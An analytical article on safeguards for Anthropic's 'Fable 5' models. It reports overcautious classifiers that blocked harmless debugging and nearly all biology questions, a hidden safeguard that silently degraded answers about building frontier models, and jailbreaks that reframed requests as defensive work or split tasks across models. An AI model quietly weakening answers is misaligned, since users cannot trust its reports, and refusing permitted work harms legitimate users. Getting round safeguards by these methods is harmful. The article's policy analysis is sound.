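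Tests before launch suggested the safeguards were hard to break. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of the requests.

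CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that on launch day, security workers joked online that the model wouldn't do basic defensive work.

### Amazon's report and the suspension

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security flaws in some code, but the researchers got similar help by presenting the task as ordinary defensive work. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

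Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury Secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

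Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. The export control order arrived that evening and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

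Fable 5 users, including people who had only used it to write reports, therefore lost all access to the model for about two and a half weeks. They could still use Anthropic's older models, but the suspension removed more capabilities and affected more people than the patch did.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. The company then tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration.

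Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers hadn't bypassed a safeguard. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and needed several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the export controls, although Moussouris believed she was the only outsider who had read the report.

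The disagreement was partly about what to call the model's output. A script that triggers a flaw can help confirm a repair or start an attack. Anthropic's rules classify exploit writing as high-risk, so the one demonstration was closer to forbidden work than the rest of the report, even though any of the weaker models could have written it.

The government has disclosed little of its evidence. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation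 of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed it and said the rules didn't require them to.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were simple enough for weaker models such as Haiku to find. Fable 5 is dangerous mainly because it might find difficult flaws that other models miss. A rewording that gets it to look for simple flaws might also get it to look for difficult ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. That is true of what the researchers obtained, but a determined attacker might have obtained more.

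But the officials haven't published evidence that the technique worked on difficult flaws. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the bypass looks minor, and the case for suspending the model was weak.

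### What the patch changed

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said one reason was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects any information that gets through in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it.

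Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique. But by Anthropic's account, she was right that a fix would make the model worse, because the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The patch was almost certain to make Claude Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Anthropic considered the bypass a minor jailbreak, the kind that mostly unblocks harmless requests. The technique also worked by resembling ordinary defensive work, so a classifier that recognises it is likely to flag ordinary defensive work too.

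### The measured loss

The clearest measurement comes from Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the July version's scores with those from June.

| Type of task | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software: building integrations | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: debugging from the records of running systems | 69.67% | 50.33% |
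| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the July version's success rate was 28% lower than the June version's. A programmer who used to get 10 working diagnoses might now get about seven. The other changes were small. In professional services, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks at least once, down from 246, so people who used Fable 5 for business tasks probably didn't notice the patch.

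The two kinds of software task count equally, so Fable 5's overall software score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8, the older model, scored 45.3% by itself. Programmers paying for Fable 5 still got better results than with Opus 4.8, but the patch cut the lead by about half on this test, from 20.2 percentage points to 9.5.

BridgeMind, a benchmark project, found a far larger fall when it reran its programming tests the day after Fable 5 returned. According to rentierdigital, a developer's blog, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and the score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 73.6 to 38.4.

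These falls are hard to interpret without knowing how BridgeMind scored tasks that the classifier diverted. If the scores are percentages and a diverted task counted as a failure, the classifier would have had to divert about 70% of the debugging tasks:

1 − (25.9 ÷ 86.2) ≈ 0.70.

BridgeMind probably counted at least some diverted tasks as failures. If it had counted Opus 4.8's answers instead, the fall would mean that Opus solved only about a quarter of the tasks, even if every task had been diverted. That would be surprisingly poor for a model that scored about 70% as well as the June version of Fable 5 on Mercor's software tasks.

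Such a score would be realistic for software that uses Fable 5 through the API without a fallback model, but it would greatly overstate the loss for people using Anthropic's own apps. Mercor's smaller drop is better evidence for them, because Mercor says blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8.

Individual reports mostly agree about which work the patch affected. Rentierdigital logged sessions in July, and every one involving authentication or a security audit was flagged, while writing and planning sessions never were. One person's log over a few days is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it fits Mercor's finding that the losses were concentrated in certain kinds of programming.

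Two other companies did not have this problem. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and saw no refusals. The tasks tested whether the model could write safe code, which the rules classify as benign. But a count of refusals can miss fallbacks, particularly in a tool that records them separately. The result is also relevant to the patch only if Endor Labs tested the July version.

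JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses Fable 5 to look for flaws in its own products. JetBrains says in Anthropic's *Securing the frontier* that the model supports this work and doesn't block it. Anthropic chose to publish this account as a customer story, so it shows that some security teams could work with Fable 5, but not that most could.

### Recovery in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the patch. Axios reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch". If that means the original launch in June, Anthropic has restored more harmless use than the July patch removed, at least on average.

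Part of this came from the new permission to search for vulnerabilities, which covers only source code, the code programmers write. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form in which people usually receive software, because attackers are more likely to need such searches. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products.

This rule change allowed much of what the July patch had blocked. In June, a bypass that got Fable 5 to find flaws in source code led to a suspension, and Anthropic then trained a classifier to block it. By September, anyone could ask Fable 5.1 to find such flaws without a bypass. In some cases the policy also allows it to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, though it may not write working exploits.

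A better classifier may account for the rest. To test this, Anthropic used a model to pick out the purely defensive conversations, such as those about secure coding or fixing known flaws, from a sample of real cybersecurity conversations. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. The rules had always permitted this work, so the drop can't be a direct result of looser rules.

The reduction could still come indirectly from the new rules. Repairing a known flaw looks much like searching for an unknown one. Once Anthropic stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code, it no longer needed to block similar requests as a safety margin, so more repairs could get through. Anthropic credits its revised policy with helping to reduce these false positives, but it hasn't published how much of the 60% reduction came from the new rules and how much from a classifier that distinguishes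 requests better.

The new classifiers don't seem to have weakened protection against what Anthropic still blocks. They flagged every example in Anthropic's test of harmful requests. Against an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Testers at Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the critical work. Anthropic expects weaker models to be able to produce such exploits without Fable's help.

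An independent programming test, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), also found an improvement. It gave models 21 tasks using Rails, a popular tool for building websites, and ran each task three times. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. The overall score barely changed, rising from 57 successful runs out of 63 to 58.

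Fable 5.1 is more capable of cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. On most Fable 5.1 interfaces, blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 79% of runs on Kryukov and Petrov's tasks. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both succeeded in 92%. A programmer whose work keeps triggering the safeguards may therefore do better by choosing Opus 5 from the start than by relying on the automatic fallback to Opus 4.8.

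Fable 5.2 followed in November. Early testing showed a 55% drop in blocked requests, which according to Anthropic did not come at the expense of protection compared with the previous model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If this reduction and the earlier 60% applied to the same requests, only 18 of every 100 original blocks would remain. That figure gives at most a rough idea of the trend, because the 60% is a drop in cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, while the 55% is a drop in blocked requests.

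### The same model with lighter safeguards

Comparing Fable 5 before and after July shows how much one patch reduced its usefulness. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, comparing them shows the combined effect of all the extra safeguards. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results mentioned earlier, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer who blogs as paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. By Anthropic's own account, therefore, the model lost those points on harmless work. Fable 5.1 solved about 8% fewer tasks than it would have with the lighter safeguards.

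The share of tasks that the safeguards interrupted could be considerably larger. If the fallback model's answers count, the gap is

share of tasks diverted × (Mythos's success rate on them − the fallback model's success rate on them).

When the fallback model is good, the safeguards can interrupt work often and still lower the score only slightly. Suppose, using invented success rates, that Mythos would solve 60% of the diverted tasks and the fallback model solves 30%. A gap of 5.1 points would then mean that the safeguards diverted about 17% of all tasks. If the fallback model solved none of the diverted tasks, the same gap would mean that they diverted only 8.5%.

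The comparison can't show how much harm the July patch did, because Anthropic had changed both the rules and the classifiers by September. It also doesn't apply to all programming. Kryukov and Petrov's results suggest that the effect is far worse on tasks worded like security reports, and Mercor's results suggest that it is far milder on ordinary business tasks. Chance variation between runs could also explain part of a gap this small.

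Any real difference between the scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has to come from the safeguards, because Fable 5.1 can't be a less capable model than Mythos 5.1. When answers get worse after an update, users often suspect that the developer has made the model itself less capable, as many did with GPT-4 in 2023, but that can't explain the lost points here. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison unless Anthropic gives them access to Mythos.

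### A scale for deciding what to patch

The dispute in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a developer must act, and the industry had no agreed standard. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

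| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

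If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Without this rule, a harmless trick could get a high total just because it was easy and well known.

Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

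By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would probably also be CJS-0, because weaker public models could do everything in it. A developer following the scale could have recorded the finding, watched for worse versions and left the classifiers unchanged. Programmers would then have kept the debugging help that Mercor found they lost in July. The developer could also have waited until it had trained a more accurate classifier, like the one Anthropic trained over the following two months.

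But the scale might not have settled the argument with the government. Assessors still have to decide whether capability gain means what a jailbreak has been shown to unlock or what it could unlock on harder problems, the question left unresolved in June. Anthropic's description starts from what a single successful jailbreak gives an attacker, which suggests the demonstrated gain. An official worried about the next attacker might prefer to score the potential gain. The developer also has an interest in a low score, so the scores would be more credible if someone else assigned them.

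The draft also lets assessors raise a level if they think the criteria underestimate the danger, but not lower it, which makes it easier to overreact than to underreact. They may raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to patch the jailbreak. This could apply to techniques that resemble ordinary defensive work, which are hard to block without hurting defenders.

None of the four criteria measures how much harmless use a patch would block. Two jailbreaks could both be CJS-2, and so rank as equally urgent, even if one uses a meaningless string of characters and the other a kind of request that thousands of programmers make every day. Patching the first could block almost no harmless use, while patching the second could repeat the losses of July. Developers could estimate this loss before release by running a new classifier on ordinary debugging traffic without letting it block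 anything, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

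## Hidden limits on requests about building AI models

When the July patch diverted a programmer's request, Anthropic's apps announced the switch to Opus 4.8. At its launch in June, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard. If someone asked for certain kinds of help with building a frontier language model, one that would compete with the strongest available, Fable 5 deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling them. The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make this safeguard visible.

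The safeguard was there from the start, so it wasn't a patch against a known workaround. But Anthropic's reason for hiding it could also apply to patches. If attackers can't see a safeguard, a developer may be able to protect the model while affecting fewer harmless requests.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure was one passage in a 319-page system card, which Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes at length. The safeguard covered requests about pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken an answer:

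- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal computation to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, and leaves the rest alone.

It's hard to weaken one skill without damaging others. Anthropic acknowledges that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. It expected the launched version to have little effect beyond making Claude worse at developing frontier models, but users couldn't check this.

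Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but terms do little to stop people willing to break them. Anthropic later added a national security argument. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the safeguards should keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

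These reasons for restricting the help would apply equally to a visible block. The case for hiding the restriction was based on its precision. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those two figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken about 3%. Some of these organisations may have been the rivals Anthropic had in mind, but the estimate doesn't separate them from harmless researchers. It also doesn't measure how much worse the answers would be.

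### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker who sees a block knows that a particular wording failed. Suppose an attacker can write 20 versions of a request, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier. If blocks are visible, the attacker can keep trying until one version works, and will succeed about 88% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the developer needs a classifier that lets through only about one version in 190. A classifier that strict will usually also block many more harmless requests.

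If the limit is hidden, an attacker who notices nothing may accept the first answer and stop. In that case, the looser classifier is enough to limit the attacker's chance of success to 10%.

Visible blocks encourage users to reword their requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes two people who described changing the vocabulary of their research to keep Fable 5 working on it, although it presumes they were mostly joking. Such a workaround helps harmless researchers, but it would also help the people Anthropic wanted to stop.

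However, the argument for hiding the limit assumes that attackers can't easily recognise a weakened answer. Someone who asks for faster chip code can run it and time it. They can also ask Opus 4.8 the same question and become suspicious if the older model does better. Judging the design of a large training system is much harder, because its faults may appear only after an expensive run. A well-funded rival can afford more of these tests than a university group can, so the limit's intended targets may have been the best able to detect it.

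Anthropic had also disclosed the limit in the system card, so a rival who had read it knew to check Fable 5's answers. The disclosure may still have served Anthropic's purpose, because a company that can't trust the model's advice on training has a reason not to use it, though the disclosure gave harmless researchers the same reason.

### The critics' case

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned" and wrote that he couldn't trust it for his own work building models. He thought Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible biology and security classifiers, even if they frustrated people, but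 asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too.

Anthropic answered, in effect, that a robust visible classifier would have taken longer or blocked more harmless requests. But the company announced the visible version a day after launch and accepted the extra false positives, a choice it could presumably have made at launch.

Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, explain its purpose or try another model, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer has no reason to, because they think it is the best answer the model can give. They may blame their own code or conclude that the approach doesn't work. GPT-5's partial answers carry a similar risk when they don't mention what they leave out, but they are meant to be as helpful as the safety rules allow, whereas Anthropic designed this safeguard to make Claude less effective at the task.

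The secrecy also meant that researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguard had affected their work. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but a cancer researcher who got a poor answer couldn't confirm that the safeguard was limited to that target. The blogger mkotlikov stresses in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the model neither refused the request nor passed it to a weaker model. Outsiders therefore had no refusals or fallbacks to count, so they couldn't check the 0.03% estimate.

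Whether a user could reasonably suspect the safeguard after a poor answer depended on how often it affected their requests. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and every weakened answer is noticeably poor. The safeguard would then explain only about one poor answer in 170 for a user whose requests trigger it at the average rate of 0.03%, but about nine in ten for a user at an organisation where it affects 30% of requests. Neither user would know which rate applied to them.

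*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to keep competitors from using its model, and points out that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users can't see. But it calls the hidden limit a serious mistake, because the limit would worry far more people than it affected. In its hypothetical example, users worry about 3% of queries, while the safeguard weakens the answers to 0.03%.

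The distrust could also spread to other safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. People who believe this may also suspect commercial motives when a model blocks biology or cybersecurity requests. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, a problem that making the safeguard visible does not address.

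### One researcher under each policy

A university researcher studying how to train models more cheaply might send 1,000 harmless requests to Fable 5. The hidden policy's safeguard would weaken three answers, while the visible policy's broader classifier would divert 30 requests to Opus 4.8. The tenfold difference is based on a comparison in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the other numbers are invented.

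When Fable 5 visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, the researcher spends an extra ten minutes correcting the answer. If Fable 5 instead gives a weakened answer without notice, the researcher loses an hour by building on it before finding the problem. Fable 5 also gives 50 poor answers for reasons unrelated to the limit. A researcher who knows about the hidden limit may spend ten minutes checking each of these against another model.

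| | Hidden limit, researcher never suspects it | Hidden limit, researcher checks poor answers | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Time lost on those requests | 3 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Time spent checking ordinary poor answers | 0 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0 |
| Total | 3 hours | 11 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A researcher who never suspects anything loses less time under the hidden limit than under the visible policy, as Anthropic intended. That advantage disappears once they check 12 of the 50 ordinary poor answers. Checking might also expose the three weakened answers sooner, but this would save less than three hours, so a researcher who checked everything would still lose more time than under the visible policy.

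The result also depends on how much time a bad answer wastes. If each weakened answer wasted more than 100 minutes, the hidden limit would be worse even for someone who never doubted the model. A flawed training setup could easily waste more than that, since a single run can last for days. But a visible classifier can also be too broad. In this example, it would be worse than the hidden limit if it diverted more than 68 of the 1,000 requests, assuming the researcher under the hidden limit checked every poor answer.

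The hidden limit therefore depended on users trusting Anthropic enough not to worry about it. Anthropic could have delayed that worry by not disclosing the limit, but then users would have had no warning, and they would probably have lost more trust in the company if someone had found out.

### What changed after the reversal

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The government's order took Fable 5 offline two days later, so users had little time to try the new version before July.

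Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility the change brought but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but thought the change didn't fully restore trust.

Developers who use the API now get a reason with each refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "frontier_llm" category for requests that could help someone develop a competing model, and the response also includes a short explanation. According to the page, harmless machine learning work can trigger this category. Developers can count these refusals, send the same requests to another model and compare the answers, none of which was possible under the hidden policy.

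The stated reason for a block doesn't always identify what triggered it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a researcher may be blocked because of a document they never mentioned in the prompt. They can report the mistake, edit the message, or turn off automatic switching, which makes the conversation pause instead of continuing with a weaker model.

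Anthropic later extended the visible safeguard to Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model line than Fable. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives developing kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips, as an example of what the safeguard covers. Opus 5 has no such classifier and now answers the requests diverted from both Fable and Opus 5.5. Because Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8, researchers should lose less answer quality with each fallback than they did in June.

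Visible fallbacks also make benchmark scores easier to interpret. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on and disclosed that Opus 5 completed the frontier development tasks that the safeguards caught, which probably lowered some scores. If the limit had been hidden, an outside tester could have mistaken the lower scores for a weakness in Opus 5.5.

Anthropic hasn't published a number for false positives in this category. It says on its help page that, as of September 2026, the rate was among the lowest of any category, and in its developer documentation it refers to "low volumes" of false positives. A low volume could mean that few people send such requests. The small group who work on training systems or chips could still be wrongly blocked often under either description. The descriptions also don't show whether errors rose after June, as Anthropic had warned they might.

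Anthropic considers mistaken refusals in this category rare, so it now charges API users for refusals even when the model hasn't produced any output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, the kind of probing that had led Anthropic to hide the limit. But the amount depends on the length of the prompt. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a researcher whose prompt includes 100,000 tokens of code pays about $1 for a mistaken refusal. An attacker could send 1,000 probes of 100 tokens each for the same price, although realistic probes would often have to be longer.

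## Biology questions and access for verified professionals

Anthropic hid its limit on AI research so that it could keep the limit narrow, but its limit on biology was visible and broad. When Fable 5 launched, the block sent nearly every biology question, however harmless, to a weaker model. The block wasn't a patch for a particular jailbreak, but Anthropic narrowed it two months later, so the case shows how much lost usefulness a developer can restore, and for which users.

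### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give someone building a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It also argued that legitimate research is hard to tell from misuse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task in the same terms.

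That is a good reason to block questions about growing viruses, but not questions about a cholesterol test. Anthropic blocked questions like the latter to save time. Building a classifier that reliably separates the two and resists jailbreaks takes repeated rounds of training and testing. The company estimated that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Ordinary users lost Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, and clinicians lost its help with clinical tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the over-blocking became a running joke. Even after Anthropic narrowed the block, one observer joked that the model still refused to explain how babies are made.

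Most of these people could still get an answer from the fallback model, and for a routine blood test that answer may have been almost as good. Drug researchers probably lost more. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly as a tool for drug discovery, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported, but the company sent questions about biological and chemical research to an older Opus model.

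### The August update

The biology classifier, like Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers, learns from a written constitution of forbidden and permitted subjects. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote this constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, so that the classifier would learn not to trigger on them. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

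Anthropic measured an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks, so someone who used to hit 20 a month would now hit about three if their questions resembled those in the tests.

The same figure suggests how broad the launch block was. Suppose the original classifier diverted 100 biology requests and the new one diverts 15. If the new one still catches everything Anthropic means to block, then at most 15 of the original 100 were harmful or dual-use, and the company was willing all along to answer at least 85. That minimum would be lower if the new classifier also lets some dangerous requests through.

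Anthropic says its retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. But it published no catch rate for either version with the announcement, so nobody outside the company can tell how many dual-use questions the new one lets through. It also cited no independent test of whether the new version is easier to jailbreak. The classifier now has a thinner safety margin, so it protects less against minor jailbreaks.

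The update did little for professional biologists. Their dual-use questions still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When the company offered credits for rare-disease research that summer, grantees could spend them on Claude Opus or other models approved for biology, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026). In *Expanding support for scientists*, published in late August, Anthropic offered up to $50,000 in credits per research project but kept biologists and chemists on Opus models rather than Fable 5, its best public model.

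### Checking the person

A better constitution can't help these researchers much, because the classifier already correctly identifies what they are asking for. A toxicologist may need exactly the information that a poisoner wants. The remaining option, which Wybitul proposed, is to check who is asking.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, lets admitted researchers use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The first participants enrolled in August, and in September the company expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Researchers can now apply, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current Mythos model.

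OpenAI's equivalent is only for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so independent biologists cannot join. According to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use before allowing more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

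Security workers have more choice. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October 2026 the company merged two schemes for getting around them. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use Mythos, and an earlier verification programme loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. The merged programme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

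| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
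| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's, says the two are similar.

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, to check whether its access tiers unlock what they are supposed to. Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards stopped the ordinary public model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. The Red Team version completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as the model without safeguards.

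The safeguards therefore don't seem to hinder a professional penetration tester with Red Team Access on this kind of work. The result for Defense Access is harder to interpret because that tier isn't meant for attacks. Most of the 46 blocks were probably intended, and the test doesn't measure how often the classifiers block a member who is analysing malware. Anthropic warns members of every tier that the classifiers may still interrupt permitted work.

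Looser access can be very valuable. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's survey of some of the partners. Nobody knows how many they would have found with the public models. Finding a flaw also protects no one until someone fixes it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined a separate public ledger of Anthropic's own findings. It listed 2,736 flaws and marked only 202 as fixed.

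It is also hard to tell how many professionals have regained access. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations in April and was due to reach roughly 200 after an expansion announced in June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The merged programme's terms don't give the number of members or rejected applicants, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the people blocked by the public safeguards it has helped.

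### Who can't get in

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to small operators. Open-source maintainers, independent researchers, regional hospitals and municipal utilities can apply, but they need a paid plan.

The Red Team tier is much harder for them. A freelance tester can't apply as an individual. A testing firm qualifies most easily with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and show evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who started a one-person business six months ago and has no accreditation or recent credit doesn't qualify. That person's work may be just as legitimate as a large firm's, but Anthropic has less evidence of it.

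Approval covers work on a member's own systems. Anyone who works on clients' systems, such as a consultant, needs a further approval for each service they offer. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a small company can't build a security chatbot on the looser model.

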